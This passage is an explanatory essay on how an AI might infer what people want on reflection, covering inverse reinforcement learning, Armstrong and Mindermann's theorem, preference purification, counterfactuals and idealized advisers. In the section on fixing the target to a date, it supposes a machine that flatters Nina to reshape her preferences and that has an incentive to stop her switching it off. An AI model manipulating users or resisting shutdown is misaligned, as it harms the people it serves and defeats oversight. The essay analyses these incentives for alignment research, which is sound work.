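Changing β couldn't have produced Model B. If the formula has no term for bias, it implies that someone who usually picks crisps prefers them, and β affects only how strong that preference is taken to be. Developers who train AI systems on human feedback can lower β to give people's answers less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to setting one level of rationality for a whole scenario, because this also discounts the answers of people who avoided the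 bias.

Nina's choices after the fan is repaired still don't show whether the smell biases her. In a third model, Model C, she has no bias and thinks crisps are a better lunch when she can smell them, so her utility gap is +0.847 with the smell and −0.653 without it. Models B and C make identical predictions in both conditions and differ only in whether the 1.5 counts as a bias or as part of her taste. If an AI gave Nina fruit while the fryer was running, it would be correcting a mistake if Model B is right, but giving her the lunch she likes less if Model C is right.

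### Why observation cannot separate wants from rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A policy π lists what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

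p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is trivial, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π satisfies the equation. Nina's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting crisps, fruit or her own ruin. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching Nina for longer would not help.

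The obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations, but they show that this doesn't work either. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations of Nina turn out to be very short:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her habits regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always does what she most wants.
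- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour and a few lines of code. No compatible explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function has to reproduce all of her behaviour. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer but don't prove it.

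Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner is replaced with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. An AI that accepted the mirror image would try to give Nina whatever she least wanted. Program length depends on the programming language, and the sensible explanation would be the shortest in some contrived language, but someone would already have to know which explanation was sensible to design that language on purpose.

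How much the theorem matters for idealized preferences depends on how the procedure is worded. QACI and Christiano's 2012 formalization rely on what a person would write in a described situation. Two explanations that match on the person's entire policy predict the same writing, even if one is the mirror image of the other. In practice, nobody knows anyone's entire policy, and explanations that match on the observed cases may differ on the rest. An instruction to work out what Nina would want without her errors, by contrast, requires knowing which parts of her behaviour are errors. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same requirement when it treats Fred's reasons for murdering Steve as a rationalization.

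### Shared assumptions and richer data

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards and rationality that people did not learn from observation. An AI could use the same assumptions.

Some of these assumptions are hard to reject. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) considers a gambler who has seen a coin land heads several times and accepts a lower payoff in order to bet on tails. The paper makes the "painfully reasonable assumption" that how much someone values money doesn't depend on coin flips, from which it follows that the gambler is making a mistake. Someone who rejected this assumption could instead say that the gambler enjoys betting on change.

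Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and mental capacity. This would count heavily against the mirror image, since a mind that worked hard to find the worst option would be using its resources badly. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could recover human goals this way in practice, and add that doing so would mean assuming those goals are roughly evolution's.

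People also share only some of the assumptions they use to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. Nearly everyone would deny that Nina is trying to ruin her life, but they might well disagree about whether the influence of the smell of crisps counts as a bias.

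Researchers have also studied what they could learn from better data. Even if the observer knows exactly how rational someone is, behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem: behaviour identifies rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential". In symbols, the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

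predicts the same behaviour as r for any function h, where s is the present situation, s′ the next one and γ the weight on the future. The function h works like a deposit that the person receives on entering a situation and pays back on leaving it.

A preference that fits someone's behaviour without causing it can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each reward to the logarithm of the probability of the action, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), always fits observed behaviour perfectly. But if a man goes to an evening class only because he wants the certificate, this reward function implies that attending class is rewarding in itself, so it would predict that he keeps going after the college stops issuing certificates. Rawat and Rust also report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine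 the rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices, which the observer doesn't know in Armstrong and Mindermann's case.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* when an AI can detect a bias from someone's choices alone. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, some of which it misperceives. Suppose an option works 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then sees it succeed 70% of the time and behaves exactly like a user who accurately perceives an option that does work 70% of the time. An AI that sees only their choices can never tell the two users apart.

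The AI can do better if the user has confirmation bias, discounting bad results more heavily the more they already believe in an option. It can make a trusted option fail many times in a row, after which an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will probably keep choosing it. This test may fail if the bias doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, and it obviously harms the user by spoiling their results. It also relies on a clear standard of error. The biased user is wrong about how often the option works, but Nina in Model C isn't wrong about anything.

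People who are still learning what they like pose a related problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before deciding that they like thrillers best. An observer who knows only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can find the best genre by copying the viewer's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to find how much the viewer likes each genre. If the viewer follows a softmax rule with increasingly accurate estimates, they still pick a comedy now and then rather than settling on thrillers for good, and the frequencies of their choices reveal how much they like each genre.

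Better models of human error help too. Skalse and Abate (2024) think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

One can also leave the division between wants and flaws uncertain. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives prior probabilities to both and updates them together from the choices that language models make in a game. This is an honest way to handle Nina's case before the fan is repaired. But it would never distinguish between Models B and C. No observation of her choices, with or without the smell, favours either model, so their relative probabilities would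 stay at their prior values.

### Traces of reflection

People sometimes reflect in ordinary life, and their conclusions can affect what they do. Nina might order a week of fruit in advance or ask for a table far from the fryer. Neither action makes much sense under Model A. Both are also hard to explain under Model C, because she would be giving up a lunch she enjoys for no apparent reason. A single advance order may therefore be better evidence than a hundred ordinary lunches that she regards the smell as a bias.

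Economists call such arrangements commitment devices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, are generally sceptical of dividing people into a rational part and an impulsive part. They accept that the division may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, or for a former user who avoids anything that might trigger a relapse. They are less convinced by economists who explain students' caution in laboratory gambles by supposing that the students have deliberately limited their access to cash.

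Commitments also depend on people's state of mind when they make them. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. If Nina's advance order depends on the hour at which she places it, it doesn't simply show what she prefers on reflection.

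Regret is ambiguous as well. Nina may regret the crisps because she now thinks she chose badly, because they gave her a stomach ache or because a colleague made a remark. She might have regretted the fruit too. Her saying that she wants to eat less fried food is direct evidence of a meta-preference, but she may be saying what she thinks she should. People also mispredict what they will want. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but who wrongly believes they will still want apples.

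No single sign of a preference is reliable, which is a reason to combine several. *How are Preferences Revealed?* distinguishes the preferences that explain someone's actions from "normative preferences", which represent the person's actual interests. According to the paper, the two should diverge more when, for example, the choice is complex or passive, the person has little experience, or someone else is marketing to them. It recommends identifying normative preferences by combining what people report with other evidence, such as what they choose when they must decide actively.

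Still, Nina's orders, regrets and statements are all behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image could explain them too. To use them as evidence of what she would want on reflection, we need an assumption, such as that what people plan calmly and try to protect from temptation usually reflects what they value. Most people would accept that, but it can't be inferred from her orders alone.

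### Subtracting the errors

Many behavioural economists would treat Nina as Model B does. They regard inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent.

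Inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice was the mistake. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash. It seems irrational for their valuations to differ so much, but the difference doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

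Infante and colleagues test whether perfect reasoning would remove such effects by imagining Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the cafeteria counter. They give him the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a computer's memory, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows everything about what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But this knowledge may not settle which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would violate by taking it.

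If they are right, idealizing someone may not remove the effect of a cue. An idealized Nina might know all about the smell and still choose crisps because of it. If a fully rational person must have a fixed ranking of cake and fruit, SuperReasoner could invent one, but Infante and colleagues argue that an arbitrary ranking would hardly be a preference that Joe had all along.

Infante and colleagues also discuss a real case of reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences conflict with expected utility theory, which Savage defended as a standard of rational choice. He rewrote the gambles as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets and saw that, in both choices, the options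 differed only on the same eleven tickets. He then asked himself whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they see no reason to think that it was the only correct repair. He could have restored consistency by reversing the first preference instead.

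They acknowledge that their criticism has limits. Some energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. This can fairly be called a mistake, because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity. Fred's choice of box A is a mistake for a similar reason. Purification works much better when success has a standard independent of the person's shifting inclinations than when someone is deciding between an apple and a chocolate bar.

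Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without an inner agent by basing it on structural rather than procedural rationality. In philosophy, structural rationality usually means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. On that view, we can say that Savage's original preferences didn't fit together without supposing that a perfect reasoner was hidden inside him. This answers the psychological objection, but preferences can often be made to fit together in several ways.

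Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest alternative, which they call regularisation. A researcher studying where unemployed people live may have to record a single home address for everyone, although some have two and others none. The researcher doesn't claim to have discovered anyone's true home. Similarly, a doctor deciding for an unconscious patient could adjust the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey until they fit a usable model, without claiming that the result was in the patient's mind. An AI that followed this approach would present a tidied version of Nina's preferences as partly its designers' work.

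### Predicting conduct in changed circumstances

One can also judge claims about someone's values without first deciding what counts as an error. Under a proposal called conditional revealed preference, such a claim should predict what the person would do in substantially different situations, for example if they had different information or expected people to behave differently. The values are then part of a larger model of the person and are only as credible as that model.

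Economists already use preferences to predict the effects of changes that have not been tried. Denmark has long had very high taxes on new cars, so its history provides little evidence of what would happen if they fell. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to calculate the effects of other taxes. A summary of past purchases would not have been enough to calculate those effects. Nina's canteen is a smaller test, which Model A fails once the fan works.

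Supporters of this proposal consider it more useful than CEV, which they think is impossible to compute. They also point out that CEV doesn't predict what people do when they learn a little more but keep their ordinary mental limits. Predictions about such modest changes can be checked, and if a model gets them wrong, there is little reason to trust its predictions about what people would want after a year of reflection.

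But a good model of Nina would also predict what she chooses when she is starving, drunk or trying to impress her manager. As with the woman and her road bike, the model's accuracy alone would not show which circumstances should count when deciding what she prefers.

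## Is there a fact about what someone would want after reflection?

Even if the idealization procedure is fully specified, including which circumstances count, there may be no right answer about what a person would want at the end of it, because the procedure never takes place. Much more ordinary claims about what would have happened raise the same doubt. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy throws a rock and a window shatters. Nearly everyone would accept that the window wouldn't have shattered if she hadn't thrown the rock, although nobody saw the window survive. Philosophers have two standard accounts of what makes such a claim true.

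### Two accounts of "would have"

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) explained counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Lewis's truth conditions depend on how similar these worlds are to each other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). The claim about Suzy is true if the window is intact in the worlds where she keeps hold of the rock and everything else is as close as possible to our world. A world in which she keeps the rock and a freak hailstorm breaks the window is too different to matter.

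Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about cases where different possible worlds are equally near to the actual one. If nobody tosses a coin, the worlds where it is tossed and lands heads seem just as near as the worlds where it is tossed and lands tails. Lewis requires an outcome to hold in all the nearest worlds where the coin is tossed, so he counts both "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" as false. Stalnaker, who works with a single nearest world, came to treat both claims as neither true nor false.

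The weak point is the measure of similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to say when particular counterfactuals are true have met intense criticism. For example, the woman who ordered a road bike at half past midnight might have gone to bed at eleven because she was more tired, or because the race finished early. Which of these possible worlds counts as nearest to the actual one could affect what she would want in the morning.

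The computer scientist Judea Pearl prefers an account based on causal models to Lewis's. He calls it "structural" after the structural equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Each model has background variables, whose causes lie outside the model, other variables that it explains, and equations for how each explained variable depends on the rest. To answer a counterfactual question, we infer the background state from what actually happened, change the condition we are asking about while leaving everything else in the model alone, and compute the result.

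Here is a full procedure for the woman with the bike. She doesn't watch the race. She sleeps for eight hours, sits down alone at the kitchen table at nine, reads her latest bank statement once and writes down whether she wants the bike. Her first answer is final. Suppose that the strength of her wish is

w = t + 3e − 2s,

where t is her standing taste for cycling, e is 1 if she has just been watching a race and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if she has the bank statement in front of her and 0 otherwise. She wants the bike if w is above zero. Before the order, we consider four values of t equally likely: −4, −1, 1 and 3.

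1. **Infer the background state.** At midnight e was 1 and s was 0, and she ordered the bike, so t + 3 must be above zero. That rules out −4 and leaves a probability of one third for each of the other values.
2. **Change the condition.** Set e to 0 and s to 1, and leave t as it is.
3. **Compute the result.** Her wish is now t − 2, which is −3, −1 or 1. She wants the bike only if t is 3, so the probability is one third.

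Without the order as evidence, the answer would have been one quarter. The first step makes the question about her in particular because it applies her taste on the actual night to the imagined morning.

If the model is right, t has one definite value and there is a fact about what she would write down. The figure of one third only measures our ignorance. If chance can intervene, for example through a dream or a friend's message at eight, even complete knowledge of her might give us only a probability. There would still be a fact, but it would be about how likely each answer was.

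Nobody can check the result directly, because she did watch the race and order the bike. If she went through the procedure tomorrow, she would already have bought a bike. But we can check similar cases. A shop could hold a random half of its midnight orders until morning and ask those customers to confirm. If the model correctly predicted the share who cancel, we would trust it more, although we still wouldn't know what any particular customer in the other half would have said. Deliberative polls, which ask people for their opinions before and after organized discussion, provide similar evidence about longer reflection.

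The more ambitious an idealization procedure is, the harder it is to find a nearby case in which someone has gone through it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that a being with "full information" would be more like a god than a well-read human, and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. He also asks what an ant would value if it had full information, and whether he would be rotten if he were an egg. These questions are phrased like the one about Suzy's rock, but no obvious measure of similarity picks out the nearest world in which an ant knows everything, and no equations that describe ants would still apply to such a creature. Carlsmith calls this a hazy worry rather than a precise objection, but it suggests that our confidence in claims about the effects of a night's sleep shouldn't automatically extend to claims about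 godlike versions of ourselves.

### When the order matters

Even modest reflection may have no single outcome if its description is incomplete. Suppose a woman starts by giving her family's interests a weight of 0.6 over those of strangers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experience A is a winter spent nursing a sick relative, which strengthens whichever way she already leans. If her weight on family is at least 0.5, A moves it halfway to 1. Otherwise, A halves it. Argument B is a good case for impartiality, which lowers the weight by 0.2.

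| Order | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

She has had the same experience and heard the same argument in both cases. In one she ends where she began, and in the other she cares much more about strangers than about family. Repeating the same reflection wouldn't make the two versions of her agree, because going through A and then B always returns her to 0.6, while another round of B and then A takes her from 0.2 to 0.

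Some order effects are small. In this example, the two orders produce results that differ by at most 0.1 for someone who starts below 0.5 or at 0.7 or higher. The difference is 0.4 for anyone who starts in between, because B, when it comes first, pushes them below the threshold at which A changes direction. So path dependence may be slight for most people on most questions but severe for those close to a turning point.

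The two accounts of counterfactuals treat the example similarly. If worlds where A comes first are as near as worlds where B comes first, Lewis would say it is false that she would end at 0.6 and also false that she would end at 0.2. We could say only that she *might* end at either. A structural model can't compute an answer until somebody sets the order or adds an equation for what determines it. Once the procedure states the order, each version has a definite answer. Railton's suggestion that a large change could consist of many small ones works only if their order makes no difference, but in this example the order changes the result.

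Such effects seem common in real life. Carlsmith describes someone who falls for a partner who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. This person moves to Delaware with the partner and is soon reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith thinks the order of books and experiences might matter just as much under idealized conditions.

He also describes two possible responses to this. One is to hope that the paths converge, so that anyone who avoids obvious missteps reaches roughly the same conclusions. The other is to tolerate some vagueness, as we do when we call people bald without knowing exactly how few hairs it takes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat bricks or fill the universe with helium, so it would be a mistake for him to pursue either. In the example above, whichever order we choose, the woman ends up putting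 no more weight on her family than she did at the start.

The philosophical point has some force. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by the writer Gwern, proposes that two lives are incomparable if some of a person's equally close informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other. Ranking them anyway would imply more precision than the subject has. An adviser could accept this and explain both paths to the woman. But a machine that has to divide her estate between her children and a charity can't leave the matter vague, because 0.6 and 0.2 would lead to different divisions.

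### Can anyone be fully informed?

Two philosophers have argued that nobody could take in everything, which undermines the hope that a fully informed person would want the same things however they came to be informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that identifying a person's good with what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable, and Connie Rosati reached a similar view in 1995.

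They start from the fact that reading about something is often a poor substitute for living it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of choosing between two films. You can learn every fact about both and still not know what effect they would have on you. If whole lives are like this, a fully informed judge must have experienced all the lives open to them. Sobel adds that living one life can make someone unable to experience another without bias. A person who has spent twenty years in a capital city won't experience a village's quiet the way a lifelong villager does.

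In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, a judge could live all these lives in two ways. A "serial" judge lives one after another and remembers them, so the earlier lives affect how the judge experiences the later ones. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 explain why Sobel thinks the second method fails too. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and a mind with all the memories may be too different from the minds that had the experiences to judge them well. The process might also drive the judge insane. We could require the judge to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go insane.

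Rosati's version is about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes your tastes in a way that choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't, because you are deciding which of your sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

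Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't show that one is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies only to theories on which the person knows everything about their options, not to theories that require them to know only as much as they are capable of knowing. Gwern rejects the premise that the judge must never make a mistake, arguing that no moral system could meet that standard. He also collects replies by others. In one, a thesis, Stephen Campbell defends rough comparisons because we make do with them in ordinary life, even for ice cream. In another, Anton Tupa doubts that knowing what something is like has much to do with evaluating it.

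Sobel himself has become less sure. In a review of Sobel's 2016 essay collection, *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble reports that Sobel now suggests comparing possible futures in pairs, so that no single mind would have to contain them all. Sobel also considers scoring each life separately, so that the share of a person's preferences satisfied within a life could determine how good it was for them. Bramble is unconvinced by either idea. He doubts that pairwise comparisons would add up to a reasonably detailed ranking, and asks how someone's preferences about their own life could be well informed if they knew little about the alternatives. Pairwise choices can also be circular, as they were with the pizza toppings.

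Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest dividing the work among many simulated versions of a person. An AI would run these versions from various starting times and along different paths, and some of them would form a parliament that votes and makes trades. No member would need amnesia, but none could compare their own life with all the others. If most possible lives ended in madness, randomly chosen members might also produce "a vote by the mad". Muehlhauser and crazy88 think such flaws could be fatal to a definition of a person's good but tolerable in a method for estimating it.

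Sobel and Rosati's argument seems to be a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, which gives people all of the AI's knowledge. HCH and QACI seem to avoid it, since there is nothing incoherent about giving people only a day or a few days at a time. But with a limited procedure, someone has to decide what the person doesn't learn, and the example of A and B shows how much that decision can affect the result.

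### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. People can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Paul calls this kind of learning epistemic transformation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a pungent fruit. If you have never tasted it, you can't tell how you will value the taste from hearing that it smells like dead rats. Some experiences also transform people personally, by changing their core preferences and goals. Paul's main example is having a first child, which can do both.

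A procedure that requires "full information" faces a dilemma when some of that information can only be learned through experience. Suppose the question is whether a woman would want a child if she knew what being a parent was like. If she can only know that by becoming a parent, the procedure has to give her a child, and she will answer as a mother who may love that child more than anything. If the procedure leaves the experience out, she answers without some of the information that matters most. Her answers in the two cases could differ, and neither would simply be her original preference with an error removed.

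Many philosophers reply that people can know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reviews several of these replies. Harman suggests that looking after a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Krishnamurthy suggests the same of babysitting or raising a cat. Zimmerman and Ullman model how people form expectations about something unfamiliar, such as a yellow grape, from the most similar things they have tried. Kind thinks that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening of babysitting. Arpaly blames "crappy" imaginations, and gives the example that few people have realized that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach.

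Paul answers Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have been transformed, so having a child would no longer be transformative for them. The replies to Paul are weakest for people who gain or lose a sense, since they may have experienced nothing similar.

Paul is concerned with a person who has to make the choice and can't imagine the result. But an outside observer can predict that someone will like durian without knowing how it tastes. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience is like depends on what the person is like and on ordinary facts that people can find out. If so, a machine with enough data about both could forecast the new parent's preferences.

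Moss's work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, shows how such a forecast could go wrong. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. With a transformative experience, it may be hard to tell which traits make someone an exception to the overall rate. This is a serious problem for prediction, but not a reason to think there is nothing to predict. Personal transformation is a bigger problem, because even a perfect forecast of the mother's wishes would leave open whether they answer a question about the woman before she had a child.

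### When the improvement destroys the question

Even a coherent way of idealizing people can give the wrong answer about what is good for them. Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the screening times. A fully informed version of this person would not want to look them up, because they would already know them. If we define what is good for people as what they would want if fully informed, looking up the times counts as worthless.

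Robert Shope named this error the conditional fallacy in 1978. It occurs when someone analyses a claim by asking what would be true under some condition, but bringing about that condition would change what the claim describes. Analyses of wishes that come from ignorance are especially prone to it. The woman with the bike may sensibly want free returns, and a patient may want a second opinion, but neither would care about these things if they knew how everything would turn out.

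Railton avoids this problem by asking what the idealized person would want their *actual* self to want, as in the example of Lonnie-Plus and Lonnie. The informed filmgoer would want their uninformed self to look up the times. Rosati calls such theories Ideal Advisor theories.

The repair depends on the informed self's goodwill towards the actual self. Shemmer compares the two to neighbours. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that doesn't show that cleaning it is good for the neighbour. In the same way, an informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We would naturally conclude that he was being cruel, not that hard work was good for the actual self. Railton requires the informed self to know everything and to reason well about how to achieve his ends, but Shemmer argues that neither condition guarantees goodwill.

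Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer finds the same circularity in the suggestion that an adviser with an educated palate might leave out fine wine because the actual person wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. That judgment relies on a prior idea of what makes things good for people. In another of his cases, the informed self has gone through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, but the actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer proposes that the advice should at least be justifiable, in principle, to somebody whom the actual person has reason to trust. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend beyond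 what the friend would accept, although requiring the friend's own agreement is a stricter test.

The circularity matters more to philosophers who want to define well-being than to AI designers. A designer can ask a hypothetical person to advise kindly without defining kindness, because the person already has a notion of it. In both Christiano's 2012 formalization and QACI, the hypothetical person acts as an adviser, writing down goals for the real world rather than choosing things to have in the imagined one. This avoids the filmgoer's problem, but it makes the result depend on how a person in strange surroundings would feel about people in the real world.

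Sobel worries that a much-improved adviser might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. We might judge our own lives that way after an accident that caused severe mental damage, because of the stark contrast with what we had lost. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that the parliament doesn't clearly solve this, since its members could share the bias. A commenter on Arbital suggests limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then see the person as misinformed but able to catch up, which is a much less hopeless condition. The suggestion is sensible, but it again works by improving the adviser less.

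The actual person also might not care what their idealized self advises. In Norlin's summary of Rosati, an adviser needs empathy to understand how much a person's constant fault-finding hurts their friends. But if that person lacks empathy, the adviser may move them no more than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would move someone who hates chocolate. Carlsmith argues that even definite advice has only the authority the actual person chooses to give it.

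### Fixing the target to a date

Yudkowsky's theory is stronger than the claim that people have definite ideal preferences. According to Arbital, when a person asks what is right, "right" refers to a "logical constant", the result of running the extrapolation on that person as they are at that moment. A logical constant is something like the millionth digit of pi, which nobody can change.

Let B₀ be a full description of someone's brain today, and let f be the extrapolation procedure. The target is then

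c = f(B₀).

The value of c is constant even though we are uncertain about it. If chance affects the outcome of reflection, f can return a probability for each answer, and these probabilities are constant too.

Arbital's main illustration is a pill that makes people want to murder. Someone thinking of taking it shouldn't reason that murder will be fine afterwards because they will then approve of it. The pill would change their later brain, B₁, and therefore f(B₁), but not f(B₀). On this theory, a person who has taken the pill wants to do something other than what is right, in the sense the word had when they asked the question. The target depends partly on what today's person would conclude with more knowledge, but not on what they would want if they became someone else.

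Defining the goal by a person's brain at a fixed date removes a machine's incentive to make that person easier to please. Suppose a machine's job is to satisfy what Nina would want on reflection, and that today she would want above all to repair her relationship with her sister. The machine estimates that it can achieve 60% of this. It could also send Nina flattering messages that gradually changed her until, even on reflection, she would want only to watch quiz shows, which it could supply without limit. If the score depends on the brain she has at the end, altering her scores 100 and helping her scores 60. If the score depends on today's brain, helping her still scores 60, but altering her might score only 5, because today's Nina would be appalled by the idea. QACI and Trott's instruction also use fixed dates and have the same benefit.

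The fixed date removes only this one incentive. A machine might still have other incentives to change Nina, such as preventing her from switching it off. It also has to infer B₀ from records and her later behaviour, which becomes weaker evidence as she changes. Calling c a constant doesn't tell us which f to use either. The woman who nurses a relative and hears an argument for impartiality has one constant for each order of those two events, and both are equally fixed.

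The choice of date can also matter. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person has a different idealized version for every moment of their life, and these versions may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that it seems ad hoc to privilege one. A designer has a reason to choose a date before the machine could have influenced anyone. But midnight on Tuesday and nine on Wednesday may both satisfy that condition, and idealization may start from a different version of the woman with the bike at each time.

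According to Bramble, Sobel's own solution is to make a person's reasons depend on their informed concerns at every time. This explains why we have reason to avoid pain next year even if we don't care about it today. But a childhood wish to drive a fire truck seems to give an adult no reason to drive one, so Sobel considers counting only desires about the time at which they are held. If a machine can influence Nina, however, counting her future concerns again rewards it for shaping them.

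Using a fixed date can still take Nina's later life into account. Today's Nina would probably want a machine to respect changes of mind she reaches herself, so f(B₀) could include an instruction to follow her later wishes, except those the machine had produced. To follow it, the machine would have to separate its own influence from everything else that had changed her, which could be very hard if she had talked to it every day for ten years.

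## How well can the results of reflection be predicted?

When people reflect under conditions set in advance, we can check a forecast of what they would want afterwards. To be useful, the forecast has to be more accurate than simply assuming that nobody changes their mind. Even an excellent forecaster will get some answers wrong if people answer the same question differently on Monday and Thursday without learning anything in between.

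### What organized discussion does to opinions

The political scientist James Fishkin introduced deliberative polling because ordinary polls record the views of people who may never have thought about the question. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions a panel of experts and then answers the survey again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the argument for these polls is counterfactual, because the result is taken to represent what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to consider the issue. Participants also choose among options that the organizers wrote.

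A deliberative poll is therefore an idealization procedure that people actually carry out, and most of its settings are written down. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed three large online polls, two of which were organized with Meta and had control groups. The 2022 poll concerned safety in virtual worlds and covered 32 countries. Organizers randomly assigned people either to take part or only to answer the two surveys, and 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls completed both surveys. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls. Participants joined up to four sessions in rooms of about five to twelve people, where an automated moderator gave each speaker up to 45 seconds per turn.

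Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion changes who agrees with whom. They used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of people's answers before and after. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the second order has nothing to do with the first. The share of pairs of people who keep their order is

(1 + τ) / 2.

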